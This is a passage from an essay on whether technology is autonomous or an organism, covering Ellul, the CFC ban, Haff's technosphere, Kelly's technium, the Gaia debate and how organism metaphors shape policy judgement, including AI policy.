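The study shows that efficiency alone can't determine the choice of design. Bicycles can be ranked by speed, but a faster one may also be more dangerous, and no measurement shows how much danger a given amount of speed is worth. Social agreement doesn't explain everything either, because the cyclists discovered on the track that air tyres were faster.

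Scholars may disagree partly because they study different examples. Thomas Misa, a historian of technology, argues that historians treat technology as a cause of history when they study large-scale change, but not when they study particular cases closely. Pinch and Bijker looked closely at a machine early in its development, when it had little of what Hughes calls momentum, while Ellul looked at whole societies over centuries.

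### Free choices with a narrow result

Ellul's defenders can accept the bicycle study and still argue that competition limits the overall result of individual choices. Once some racers had air tyres, the others could switch or keep solid tyres and lose. Nearly all of them switched, although each was free to choose.

Farming is an example of how this works in a market. Suppose wheat sells for 105 dollars a tonne and costs 100 to grow. A new variety brings the cost down to 80, so the first farmers to plant it make 25 dollars a tonne instead of 5. As more farmers plant it, the supply of wheat rises and the price falls to 85. Farmers who keep the old variety now lose 15 dollars a tonne, while those who switched make 5, as they did before. Nobody forced them to switch, and any of them might have preferred that no one did.

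This is a good reply to the view that free individual choices guarantee control over the result. But it is the market that narrows the choices here. If the government paid farmers a fixed price for the old variety, many would keep growing it. So the test of Ellul's view is whether people can change the rules under which they compete.

### How governments stopped CFCs

They have done so at least once, with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Early refrigerators used poisonous gases that sometimes leaked and killed people. Around 1930, chemists working for General Motors developed CFCs as a safe replacement, and manufacturers later also used them in spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

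A company that gave up CFCs on its own risked losing customers to one that didn't, as the reply based on competition predicts. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 changed that by limiting production in every country that joined and restricting trade with those that stayed out. Governments later tightened the limits, and rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996. The rest agreed to do so by 2010.

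This was feedback in Ellul's sense. Scientists measured a harmful effect that no refrigerator company had been looking for, and governments dealt with it at the source by ending production.

Ellul could answer that refrigeration itself never stopped. Many manufacturers switched to gases called hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but trap far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016 governments agreed to cut those too. CFCs had themselves replaced poisonous gases in refrigerators, so this is the chain of solutions and new problems that he described.

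His first law also holds, because it covers only techniques taken together. But this makes it much less alarming than it sounds, since people who want to stop something usually want to stop one technique, such as a pesticide or a weapon, and the law doesn't rule that out.

The knowledge of how to make CFCs has also survived, much as Arthur and Polak's program kept counting circuits that had gone out of use. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after the discovery, so the ban worked partly because people were still monitoring the air. Governments have found it much harder to give up coal than CFCs. With CFCs, it also helped that only a few companies made most of the world's supply and that some of them could sell the replacements.

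## The whole technological system as one organism

Some writers think the world's technology and the people who run it together form something like a single organism. In their view, people can never do much more than change one part of it from within, as governments did when they ended most CFC production. Butler mostly compared single engines and lines of engines with living things, but the organism these writers describe includes every engine, the factories that make engines, and the workers in those factories.

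### Haff's technosphere

The geologist Peter Haff calls this system the technosphere and ranks it with the atmosphere, the oceans, the rocks and the biosphere (all the Earth's living matter). He counts most of the world's people among its parts, along with farm animals, computers, legal documents, armies and whole countries. Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, gives six rules for how people relate to it:

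1. Inaccessibility: large parts of the technosphere can't directly influence the people in it.
2. Impotence: most people can't significantly influence large technological systems.
3. Control: nobody can control a technological system that has more kinds of behaviour than they have themselves.
4. Reciprocity: a person can interact directly only with systems of their own size.
5. Performance: most people must do at least some work that keeps the technosphere running.
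6. Provision: the technosphere must give most people surroundings in which they can survive and function.

A national railway, for example, is too large to interact directly with one passenger, so it affects her through things of roughly her own size, such as a ticket barrier or a guard. She can argue with the guard but not with the railway as a whole. Her fare helps keep the trains running, and they take her to the job that pays for her food.

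The rule of control draws on the work of Ross Ashby, an early theorist of control systems. In a simple form, his result is

number of possible outcomes ≥ D ÷ R

Here D is the number of different disturbances a controller faces, and R is the number of different responses it has. The result assumes that one response never produces the same outcome for two disturbances. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, the controller can't hold the system to fewer than 4 outcomes. This is a serious limit for somebody who wants exactly one outcome, but 3 responses are enough if all 4 outcomes are acceptable. For example, governments could stop a chemical company from making CFCs without matching everything the company could do.

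The rule also applies to one person at a time, while governments act for millions. Haff counts governments as parts of the technosphere, so by his definition, when a government bans a chemical, the technosphere is changing itself. This makes human control hard to identify, because he treats the people in control as part of what they control. He does allow that people can influence the technosphere. In a passage that *Hierarchical Transitions + the Rules of the Technosphere* quotes, he says only that it "will tend to resist attempts to compromise its function".

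His argument that people depend on technology is stronger. He estimates that about 10 million people lived on Earth before modern technology and that nearly 10 billion soon will, so about 999 in every 1,000 owe their existence to technological systems. Synthetic fertiliser alone accounts for about 40 per cent of the protein people eat.

Haff (2023), in *Technosphere*, adds a rule of agency, under which every physical system, conscious or not, has the purpose of ensuring its own survival. A whirlpool would then have the same purpose as a bacterium, so the rule gives no reason to think that the technosphere is more like a bacterium than like a whirlpool.

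### How big is it?

In 2016 a group led by the geologist Jan Zalasiewicz estimated that the physical technosphere weighs about 30 trillion tonnes, or more than 50 kilograms for every square metre of the Earth's surface. In 2020 Emily Elhacham and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute of Science estimated that human-made things in use weigh about 1.1 trillion tonnes, roughly the dry weight of all living things. Zalasiewicz's figure is about 27 times larger, mainly because his group counted farm soil, the disturbed ground under cities, and trawled seabed.

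The technosphere uses about 600 exajoules of energy a year, an average of about 19 terawatts, or roughly 2,300 watts per person. A human body runs on about 100 watts.

Haff thinks this energy use presents people with a dilemma, because improving human life and preparing for disasters require more and more energy, but no system can increase its energy use forever. He is certainly right about the limit. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, in about 440 years it would equal all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. But it is doubtful that better lives and disaster preparation require ever more energy. Britain uses at least a quarter less energy than it did in 2000, and its people are not worse off for it, though the fall is partly because other countries now make many of the goods they buy.

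He suggests a short-term compromise in which people support rising energy use and the technosphere, in return, directs the energy into fields such as medicine. But only people could keep such a bargain, because governments and companies would have to decide where the energy went.

### Kelly's technium

The writer Kevin Kelly calls the world's technology and culture the technium. In his essay *Only One Machine*, he describes how a knife carves an axe handle, the axe shapes a beam for a blacksmith's bellows, the smith makes a plough, and the plough feeds a city. Kelly concludes that every tool depends on others and that there is only one machine, just as there is only one life, a line of dividing cells about 4 billion years old.

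The comparison conflates two kinds of connection. An ant and an anteater are related because they share an ancestor, and they would still be related if no anteater had ever eaten an ant. The tools Kelly describes are connected because people need some of them to make others. That is a reason to call technology a network, but a network of suppliers can be very densely connected without being one individual.

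Kelly argues in *Humans Are the Sex Organs of Technology*, from his blog The Technium, that the technium also has its own agenda, even though it depends so heavily on people. He compares it to human minds, which would die if all animal life died but still pursue aims that no other animal has.

This is right, but it only removes an objection. We believe that minds have their own agendas because people do things that their bodies' needs don't explain, such as going on hunger strike. Kelly would have to find something the technium does that people's aims don't explain. A result that nobody wanted isn't enough, because drivers who all want to get home can produce a traffic jam, which has no agenda.

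Kelly offers a feedback loop as evidence that technology has its own agenda. Technology makes people richer and gives them more leisure, so they consume more and make more technology. He says a system with its own agenda would develop this strategy. Perhaps it would, but the same loop would exist if technology had no agenda and people just wanted to be rich.

He admits that no technology yet reproduces or sustains itself without people, and explains this by saying that the technium is still an infant, with people as its parents and, for now, its sex organs. Robots already help to build robots, and he thinks technology will eventually do the rest by itself. The infant comparison is weak support for this prediction, because we know what a baby will become only from having seen other babies grow up. Nobody has seen a technium grow up, so its dependence on people might be temporary or permanent.

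### Luhmann and Ellul

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) thought that society consists of communications, not people. On his theory, a modern society contains several systems, such as law and the economy, that each interpret the world in their own terms. Law sorts everything into legal and illegal, and one legal decision leads to another. He borrowed the term autopoiesis from biology to describe systems that produce themselves in this way.

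Lovasz (2023), in *Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the autonomy of technology*, argues that technology is also a system of this kind, independent of both people and the rest of society. Luhmann didn't think so. He regarded most tools as "trivial machines", which can't create or maintain themselves, and placed technology outside society, in its surroundings. But he thought high technology such as nuclear power was harder to control, because its risks become known only in use and people can manage them only with more technology.

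Lovasz draws on André Reichel, who proposed in 2011 that technology sorts everything into what works and what fails. On Reichel's account, engineers only "irritate" this system rather than direct it, and it responds in its own terms. Lovasz adds Ellul's view that technology is independent of all other systems and also dominates them. He gives the example of remote work, which separates people from one another while tying each of them more closely to the network.

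A weakness of Reichel's proposal is that a self-referential system is supposed to supply its own standard of success, but technology's standard comes from outside technology. Law supplies its own, since courts can settle whether a contract is legal by consulting other law. A dam, however, may work for the power company and fail for people who fish upstream. Consulting other dams can't settle whether it works, so we have to ask what the dam is for.

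Lovasz notes some evidence against Ellul, including the 1925 treaty against poison gas and the 1997 treaty against landmines, which most countries have respected. The landmine treaty has since become weaker evidence, because in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, moved to leave it for fear of invasion. Their decision supports Ellul's point about competition, although the competition here is between armies.

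Lovasz defends Ellul mainly by arguing that Ellul described a tendency towards closure, not a finished state. This makes Ellul's claim more plausible but harder to test, because almost any degree of human control is compatible with a tendency to lose it.

### Polak's technological organism

Jason Polak (not the Polak who worked with Brian Arthur) makes the argument for a more general audience in *Technology is becoming a cohesive organism*, an online chapter he last updated in 2025. He treats people as the organism's cells and divides technology's history into three stages. In his account, technology resembled simple life and did little damage before fossil fuels and modern communications. It then gained a nervous system, fast transport and communication, and became a parasite on people and the planet. Now it is gaining a brain through artificial intelligence. He adds that a fourth stage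 might follow, in which technology discards people.

In his account, the organism grows through the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by doing something that leaves everyone worse off if they all do it. Early drivers gained an advantage from cars and others had to follow, which led to roads through wild habitats and a warming climate. The description is often accurate, but the dilemma already explains the growth through the choices of people who want an advantage, so an organism that "wants" to grow adds nothing to the explanation.

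Polak also argues from emergence, in which a complex whole has properties that its parts lack. No single ant knows how to build a colony, and no single neuron is conscious. These examples show that a whole can have surprising properties, but they don't show which ones it will have. For example, a sand dune has a shape that no grain has, but it has no desires.

### Four tests

The technosphere can be compared to a bacterium, an ant colony, and all life on Earth. The ant colony is the best example of an organism made of separate animals.

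| | Bacterium | Ant colony | The Earth's life | Technosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it make its own boundary? | Yes, a membrane | Partly; ants attack strangers | No | No |
| Does it maintain itself? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely, if people count as parts |
| Does it reproduce? | Yes | Yes, through new queens | No | No |
| Do its parts serve the whole? | Yes | Mostly | Disputed | Sometimes |

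Estimates of the technosphere's mass differ by a factor of 27 because they include different things. Estimates of a cow's mass wouldn't vary nearly as much, because it is clear where the cow ends and the field begins. Some parts of the technosphere do help to maintain their own boundaries, as a factory does with a fence or a bank does with passwords, but the boundary of the whole is only where a researcher chooses to draw it.

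The technosphere does much better on self-maintenance. The lunar factory fell short of full closure because it couldn't make its own microchips, but the technosphere makes both microchips and the machines that produce them. It needs only raw materials and energy from outside. One objection is that it feeds and shelters the people in it but doesn't build them as a cell builds its enzymes. This isn't decisive, because cells don't build their mitochondria from scratch either.

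The technosphere has never reproduced. A new city or factory is growth, like a new branch on a tree, because it keeps trading with the rest of the system. A self-copying factory on another planet might count as offspring if it made everything it needed without depending on Earth.

The parts of an organism serve the whole partly because they have no other way to reproduce. A skin cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but it helps the body pass on the same genes through eggs or sperm. *Hierarchical Transitions + the Rules of the Technosphere* likens people to such cells, drawing on the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who argues that cells gave up some of their independence when multicellular life evolved. Plant cells, for example, have rigid walls that hold them in place.

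Most city dwellers have also lost the ability to survive on their own, which is a real resemblance. But they can still decide for themselves to have children, join a rival firm, go on strike or vote to close a power station. Haff's rule of performance requires only that most people do "at least some" tasks that keep the system running. Members of a tennis club also do some tasks that keep it running, and they remain separate people with separate aims.

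### The objection to Gaia

Biologists have already argued at length about whether something planet-sized can be an organism. In the 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock proposed the Gaia hypothesis, that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth fit for life through feedback, much as a body keeps its temperature steady. He sometimes called Gaia an organism.

Richard Dawkins objected in 1982 that natural selection couldn't have produced a planet that regulates its own climate. The biochemist Ford Doolittle quotes the passage in *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia*. Animals have good hearts because animals with worse hearts left fewer offspring. For the Earth to have acquired good climate control in the same way, there would have to be many dead planets whose controls had failed, and the successful planets would have to spread copies of their life to new ones. The Earth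 has no such rivals and no offspring. If forests happen to keep the climate steady, this is a lucky side effect of trees growing for their own benefit.

Ecosystems on Earth could be said to reproduce, as when a new pond fills with life from older ponds. Doolittle (2025), in *Darwinizing Gaia*, uses a point from Peter Godfrey-Smith to explain why selection still can't work on them. The frogs may come from one pond, the weeds from a second and the snails from a third, so the new pond has too many parents to especially resemble any of them.

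All of this applies to technology. There is one technosphere, and it has no offspring. A new town gets its sewers, schools and power supply from a dozen places, so it is not the offspring of any one of them.

The technosphere may still have features that help it last, but the objection shows that selection among technospheres didn't produce them. Polak says that the technological organism evolves defences against attack, and Haff expects the technosphere to resist interference. Companies do defend themselves, and competition can favour the ones that do it well, but what protects a company may harm the technosphere as a whole. For example, a coal company that delays climate laws for ten years protects itself but makes the technosphere less likely to last.

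### Selection through survival

In the 1980s, Doolittle made the same objection to Gaia as Dawkins, but he later changed his mind. He now argues that selection can work through differences in how long things last, even if none of them reproduces.

Suppose there are 1,000 lakes and life never spreads between them. In half of them, the living community has a 50 per cent chance of surviving each century, and in the other half it has a 90 per cent chance. After ten centuries, we should expect about 174 of the sturdier communities to remain and fewer than one of the others, even though no community has reproduced.

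Lasting longer also gives a community more time to improve. If each community has a 1 per cent chance per century of gaining some new protection, a fragile one has about a 2 per cent chance of gaining it before dying out, compared with about 9 per cent for a sturdy one.

Doolittle finds the population that Dawkins asked for in the Earth's own past. All living things descend from a single ancestor that lived more than 3.5 billion years ago. Other cells must have been alive at the time, but their lines died out. He thinks ours survived for reasons such as a shared chemistry that lets most organisms eat some other organism. The surviving line is the living part of Gaia, so its recycling of nutrients could be an adaptation after all.

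Godfrey-Smith calls selection without reproduction "a pale analogue" of Darwin's process. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* nevertheless counts it as properly Darwinian, because it explains why the survivors have the features they do. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* makes a more practical objection: without copying and mutation, total variation can only shrink. In its example, a lake that gained a useful protection couldn't pass it to the empty lakes around it. *The evolution of Gaia(s)* adds that survival alone doesn't explain why a planet would tend to acquire such protections.

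So selection through survival seems real but weak. It is good at removing what doesn't last but poor at building anything as intricate as an eye.

Selection has had even less opportunity to work on technology. Before about 1500 there was something like a population of technological systems, since people in the Americas, Australia and Eurasia had largely separate tools and crops. Some local systems failed, such as that of the Norse farmers in Greenland, who disappeared in the fifteenth century. But the worldwide system that followed absorbed much of what the others had, including potatoes, maize and rubber, rather than simply outlasting them.

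Doolittle could answer that competition continues inside a single line of life, because some branches outlive others, and that regions or industries could outlive one another in the same way. But this works only if one region or industry can fail without ruining the rest. If Kelly is right that every tool depends on many others, failures will tend to spread, leaving fewer separate survivors for selection to favour. The system has also been industrial for only about 250 years, which is little time to test whether it lasts.

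Another of Doolittle's ideas fits technology better. He suggests that a pattern of interaction, such as the cycling of nitrogen, can persist by supporting any species that can carry out one of its steps, even as the species change. The QWERTY keyboard persists in a similar way. Its designers spread out common pairs of letters to stop typewriters from jamming, which is no longer a problem on modern keyboards. But manufacturers keep selling the layout because people have learned it, and people learn it because manufacturers sell it, so it has outlasted its original machines and typists. However, the persistence of one arrangement of keys doesn't make the technosphere an individual.

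Someone who thinks technology is an organism could also defend that view without appealing to evolution. Meynell and Lopez, in *Gaia*, argue that the Earth is an organism but not a "Darwinian individual", meaning one that evolves by natural selection, so critics like Dawkins are attacking the wrong claim. If Meynell and Lopez are right, having no offspring wouldn't rule out the technosphere as an organism. Its lack of a boundary and the independence of its parts would still count against it.

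### What happens to the waste?

Bacteria spread, change their surroundings, and break down dead matter so that other organisms can reuse it. Plants and algae turn roughly 100 billion tonnes of carbon a year into new growth, and animals, fungi and bacteria release nearly all of it. Well under 1 per cent ends up buried in sediment.

The technosphere recycles comparatively little of its material. According to a 2025 report by the Dutch foundation Circle Economy, the world uses about 106 billion tonnes of materials a year, of which only 6.9 per cent come from recycled sources. The foundation's first global report, in 2018, put the share at 9.1 per cent. Recycling rates vary widely by material. People recycle most scrap steel but only about 9 per cent of plastic waste, and in 2022 they properly collected and recycled about 22 per cent of discarded electronics.

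Bacteria decompose a leaf for energy and materials. They can use the pieces because nearly all living things build their proteins from the same twenty amino acids. A broken concrete wall contains no useful energy, and crushing it takes energy. A phone contains dozens of elements in tiny amounts, and separating them often costs more than they are worth. Steel is an exception because magnets can pick it out of rubbish and melting it takes less energy than making new steel from ore.

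Growth also keeps the recycled share low. If the use of materials grows by a fraction g each year and things last for L years, the share that could come from recycling is at most

(1 + g)⁻ᴸ

If the economy grows 3 per cent a year and products last 30 years, the products thrown away today were made when output was about 41 per cent of its present level. Even if people recycled all of them, they would recover only the output of that smaller economy. Much of what the world uses also can't be recycled, because people burn it as fuel or eat it.

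### Immature, a parasite, or no organism?

The technosphere keeps much of the material it takes in, as a growing child does, which makes the idea that it is immature more plausible. The ecologist Eugene Odum proposed in 1969 that ecosystems get better at holding on to nutrients and recycling them as they mature. If the technosphere develops in the same way, it will recycle more when it stops growing.

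The technosphere may come to recycle more of its material, but calling it immature gives us no reason to expect this. A child grows up because it has inherited a way of developing that worked for its ancestors. The technosphere has no ancestors, so we have no basis for saying what its adult form would be, or whether it has one. The share of material it recycles has so far been falling.

Polak's view that the technosphere has become a parasite has a different problem. He says that people are its cells and also that it feeds on them, but a parasite's own cells aren't its host. He could say that the host is the rest of nature, and overfishing and deforestation fit that description. However, about four-fifths of the technosphere's energy comes from fossil fuels, the remains of ancient organisms that bacteria never fully broke down. Burning these fuels finishes the decay and returns their carbon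 to the air. In this respect the technosphere is more like a decomposer than a parasite, but it works dangerously fast. It releases about 10 billion tonnes of fossil carbon a year, and plants and oceans absorb only about half of what people emit.

The waste does not prove that the technosphere isn't an organism. *The Thermodynamics of Life as a Speculative Model for Planetary Technology* distinguishes living things from systems like flames, which exhaust the energy differences that keep them going. A technosphere running on fossil fuel looks more like a flame, but living bacteria in a flask also use up their broth.

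The best reasons to deny that the technosphere is an organism are that it has no boundary of its own and no offspring, and that its human parts have their own lives. Poor recycling isn't a good reason, because a cow doesn't recycle its own dung either, but leaves it to beetles and bacteria. The technosphere's waste is still a problem, because nothing outside it lives on old concrete and broken phones. People have to recycle these themselves, and they usually do so only where it pays or where the law requires it.

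## What organism language leaves out and how it affects judgement

Philosophers explained organisms as machines long before writers explained technology as an organism. Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms ≠ Machines*, traces the idea to René Descartes and notes that the comparison changed as engineering advanced. Biologists compared the body to a clock in the seventeenth century, a steam engine in the eighteenth, a chemical factory in the nineteenth and a computer in the twentieth. They still speak of genetic programs and molecular switches. This makes the reverse comparison partly circular. A computer program seems to resemble DNA in part because biologists had already described DNA as a program.

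### Canguilhem turns the comparison round

In *Machine and Organism*, an essay from the 1940s, the French philosopher and historian of medicine Georges Canguilhem (1992) argues that Descartes got the order of explanation wrong. Descartes imagined God building a machine that imitated the human body, so he needed a living body to copy and someone to build the machine before he could explain life mechanically.

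We can explain how a clock runs by describing its springs and wheels, but to explain why it exists we have to mention people who wanted to know the time. Canguilhem concluded that we should understand machines through the organisms that make and use them, and he called machines organs of the human species. Butler similarly saw machines as detachable limbs.

He also argued that a machine is tied more narrowly to its purpose than an organism is. In one experiment, the biologist Robert Courrier moved a placenta out of a pregnant rabbit's uterus, and it attached to the intestine. Courrier also removed the ovaries. The placentas still in the uterus aborted, but the one on the intestine came to term. In another experiment, Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a complete larva, whereas a half-built engine cut in two doesn't become two engines.

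Computers weaken this contrast, since different software can make the same laptop work as a typewriter or a cash register. But the hardware isn't as flexible, since a cooling fan can't take over for a failed memory chip.

Canguilhem concludes that life is the basis of machines "as long as a machine cannot construct itself". If a self-copying factory ever ran for many generations without people, an explanation of the first factory would still have to refer to people, but an explanation of the hundredth might not.

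The older comparison also had practical effects. The American engineer Frederick Taylor studied factory workers as if their bodies were machines and tried to eliminate every movement that added nothing to output. Canguilhem reports that some of these movements turned out to be biologically necessary, and that industry then began to adapt machines to bodies instead. *Canguilhem and the Machine Metaphor in Life Sciences* concludes more generally that when a metaphor doesn't suit its object, the resulting knowledge is less accurate.

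### Simondon's engine and the greenhouse flower

Gilbert Simondon thought that good machines come to resemble living things as engineers improve them, but he refused to equate the two. In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*, published in French in 1958, he compares early engines with later ones. Each part of an early engine did one job and otherwise didn't interfere with the rest. In a later air-cooled engine, the fins that get rid of heat also stiffen the top of the cylinder, which keeps it from bending under the pressure of the gas. Simondon called this growing integration "concretization".

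For Simondon, a thing is artificial to the extent that people must keep protecting it from the natural world, whether or not they made it. A plant can therefore become more artificial over time. Gardeners have produced double flowers that have many petals but no seeds, so the plant needs a heated greenhouse to survive and a gardener to propagate it. An engine can become less artificial as it comes to need less of this protection.

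But he insisted that machines only tend towards the integration that living things have from the start. He also wanted to ban comparisons based on outward appearance and to study how energy and information move inside a machine. A toy dog that wags its tail looks more like a dog than a thermostat does, but the thermostat works more like the system that keeps a dog warm.

Simondon exaggerates how well the parts of an organism fit together. Our food and air share a passage in the throat, for example, so we can choke. He supports his objection better when he argues that physical causes alone would never have produced most well-integrated machines, because somebody had to think of what they were for.

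### Whose ends does it serve?

Nicholson grants that organisms and machines both use energy, have parts that differ from the whole, and work towards ends. Like Jaeger, he thinks the most important difference is that an organism serves its own ends, while a machine serves those of its maker or user. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin, an elephant's heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant, but the pump in an air conditioner moves fluid for the good of the person who wants a cool room.

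A cow digests grass to stay alive, even if it also gives milk for a farmer. Nicholson addresses this apparent exception in a footnote, saying that people have "hijacked" the activity of domestic animals and added functions that it wouldn't have in nature.

In Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, the biologist Michael Levin objects that people who contrast organisms with machines often don't specify whether they mean twentieth-century machines or today's very different ones. Nicholson's test holds up fairly well against this objection because it depends on who benefits, not on how advanced the machine is. The result would change only for a machine that maintained itself.

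Asking who benefits is a good way to begin investigating a technology, but the test misses harmful technologies that benefit no one. The Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, kept infecting computers for years after its makers had apparently abandoned it. By then it served nobody's ends, and unlike an organism, it had no need to maintain itself.

### Leroi-Gourhan's limits

André Leroi-Gourhan, who arranged tools into lineages, had a good reason for comparing them with animals. Feyles quotes his example of the tuna, the whale, the boat and the ichthyosaur, an extinct marine reptile. All four are tapered because water resists them in the same way. This analogy meets Mary Hesse's condition because the same cause produces the same feature.

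Leroi-Gourhan saw another limit to the likeness between technology and organisms, besides the intention behind every tool. Technology passes on acquired improvements. A blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles he develops at work, but if he finds a better shape for an axe, he can use it for every later axe and teach it to his apprentices.

These differences affect how easily people can correct a mistake. Evolution has never separated the paths of food and air in the human throat, but oil companies could take lead out of petrol as soon as governments required it. By 2021 no country sold leaded petrol for cars. The phase-out took decades because of money and politics, but it didn't depend on selection over generations of cars. Someone who thinks of technology as an evolving species may expect its faults to be harder to remove than they are.

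Software fits the comparison with organisms less well than engines do. Feyles draws on the philosopher Jacques Derrida, who used "writing" in a very broad sense, to argue that a program is closer to a piece of writing than to a body. Biologists also call DNA a text, so this doesn't completely separate software from life. But comparing programs to writing is a reminder that people write them and can edit them. The comparison with writing fits trained AI models less well, because nobody wrote the numbers in them one by one.

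### What "technology wants" leaves out

Simondon noticed that educated people who would never attribute good or bad intentions to a figure in a painting still spoke of machines as if they had souls and threatened humanity. This habit has political consequences, because saying that "technology wants to spread" leaves out the owners, engineers and regulators whom people could question or vote out.

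In *Technology is becoming a cohesive organism*, for instance, Jason Polak complains about successive generations of mobile network, from 3G to 5G. He thinks each brought the average person little benefit, "yet, technology marches on". With the people restored, the German part of the story goes something like this:

Engineers from phone companies and equipment makers agreed on a standard for 5G, and in 2019 German officials auctioned radio frequencies for it. Four companies paid about 6.5 billion euros because each feared losing customers to the others. The officials also required the established networks to bring fast mobile internet to 98 per cent of households by the end of 2022.

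The longer version includes several decisions that somebody could have made differently. It also shows that the network spread partly because the government demanded it, which "technology marches on" leaves out. A German who disliked the result could write to the regulator about the next auction.

Many countries introduced 5G within a few years of one another, and organism language captures that pattern better than a list of German officials does. The list may also suggest that these officials controlled more than they did, since none of them decided how many working phones Germans would throw away. But we can describe such a pattern without organism language by saying that companies in many countries faced the same competition.

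Polak partly does this himself. He writes that the organism "wants" to grow because people want it to, and he blames the leaders of AI companies for its latest stage.

Comparing machines with human organs can also hide the people involved. *Machine and Sovereignty* discusses Henri Bergson's claim that nineteenth-century machinery had suddenly enlarged humanity's body while its soul stayed the same size. Bergson blamed the First World War on this mismatch and called for new "moral energy". But particular governments declared war on others in 1914, and treating humanity as a single body leaves them out of the explanation.

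Leaving people out of the description can also help a company avoid paying damages. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website misinformed a passenger about how to claim a bereavement fare. When he sought a refund, the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

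### The defence from selfish genes

Scientists have used equally strange language with success. Richard Dawkins published *The Selfish Gene* in 1976, and the philosopher Mary Midgley objected, "Genes cannot be selfish or unselfish, any more than atoms can be jealous". Dawkins replied that he had defined selfishness by its effects, without reference to motives. A gene is selfish in his sense if its effects help it spread at the expense of its rivals.

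The metaphor led biologists to ask whether genes in the same body might have conflicting interests. Around 1990 David Haig and others applied this question to pregnancy. A female mammal may have offspring by several males, so the genes a fetus inherits from its father can spread if the fetus takes more food from its mother, even if her later offspring by other males get less. Her own genes spread more if she shares food more evenly among her offspring. Therefore, among genes that work only when inherited from one parent, those from the father should tend to promote growth and those from the mother should tend to restrain it.

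In 1991 researchers found this pattern in mice. In most tissues of a mouse fetus, only the father's copy of a gene called *Igf2* is active, and it makes the fetus grow. Only the mother's copy of another gene, *Igf2r*, is active, and it helps remove the growth factor that *Igf2* produces.

Biologists could replace "the gene wants" with "gene variants that do this leave more copies" and then check the claim, so the phrase worked without anyone having to believe that genes have desires.

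The phrase "technology wants" sometimes passes the same test. "Apps want your attention" can mean that companies keep and copy the designs that hold people's attention longest, which researchers can measure. The claim that technology as a whole wants to grow is much harder to translate, because there is only one technosphere and it has no rivals to out-reproduce. Nicholson makes a related distinction about the view of organisms as machines, which he thinks is useful for suggesting research but poor as a theory of what organisms are.

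### Can a metaphor change a decision?

The psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky tested how metaphor affects judgement in 2011, in five experiments with nearly 1,500 people. Participants read a short report about rising crime in an invented city, then wrote what they thought the city should do. One version of the report called crime a wild beast preying on the city, and another called it a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime statistics.

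In the first experiment, about 74 per cent of those who read about a beast mainly proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about a virus. The rest of the virus group were more interested in causes such as poverty and poor schools. When asked what had influenced them, most people pointed to the statistics, and hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor.

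The timing of the metaphor seemed to matter, since it had no clear effect when it came at the end of the report, after people had read the facts. Having people think of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before they read a report that used neither word also had no clear effect. This suggests that the metaphor worked by shaping how people understood the facts as they read them.

Gerard Steen and two colleagues found no effect of the metaphors in four follow-up experiments in 2014. They added a version of the report that didn't describe crime as a beast or a virus, and in two of the experiments they asked for people's opinions before as well as after reading. People favoured enforcement more after reading the report, whichever version they saw. Without the earlier opinions and the plain version, researchers could have mistaken part of this general shift for an effect of the metaphor.

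Steen's participants judged a list of five measures, while participants in the first 2011 experiment wrote their own. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about the listed measures had shifted, and reported finding the effect again with an updated list. If the effect depends on how the answers are worded, it is probably not very strong.

Later work suggests that metaphors have a modest influence on judgement. In 2017 Stephen Flusberg, Teenie Matlock and Thibodeau had about 3,000 Americans read about efforts to cut carbon emissions. Those who read about a "war" on climate change felt more urgency than those who read about a "race". In 2018 Stephanie Van Stee combined the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis and found that metaphorical messages were slightly more persuasive on average than literal ones.

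None of these studies tested the metaphor of technology as an organism. Participants were also especially likely to be swayed by a metaphor about Addison, because they had no opinions about the city and read about it for only a minute or so. A legislator who has spent months on a bill may be harder to sway, unless the metaphor had already determined what the bill was about.

### Metaphors in AI policy

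*AI is Like…*, a 2023 review by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, collects 55 comparisons people have used for AI, including an organism, a brain, an animal, a tool and hidden human labour. Maas argues that such comparisons can affect which systems people build, which effects researchers study, which problems reach lawmakers and how judges apply existing laws.

The law gives some support to the idea that organism language affects judgement. The same accident involving an AI system could lead to different verdicts if a court treated the system as a dangerous animal rather than an ordinary product. The court would ask whether a product was defective, but for a dangerous animal it might ask only who kept it, because in many countries even a careful keeper must pay for the harm a tiger does.

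The tiger comparison also shows that people can describe a technology as an organism and still hold its owner responsible, as long as the comparison includes an owner. Calling an AI system a wild species leaves out the owner, but calling it somebody's tiger implies that the owner is more responsible than usual.

Maas wants people to notice the analogies they use. He doesn't propose giving analogies up, which he doubts is possible, and he doesn't recommend a favourite. His review catalogues analogies and makes an argument about them, but it can't show how often a metaphor changed what lawmakers wrote. They may also choose a metaphor because they already favour the policy it suggests.

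### Contain it, breed it or kill it

Each kind of organism suggests its own remedy, and each remedy works only under certain conditions.

| If technology is like... | the remedy seems to be... | which works only if... |
|---|---|---|
| a pathogen | containment | someone can close the routes by which it spreads |
| a domestic animal | selective breeding | people control the copying and can see the traits they are choosing |
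| a child | patient upbringing | it will mature in a way that we can predict |
| an enemy organism | killing it | it has a vital part, and people can live without it |

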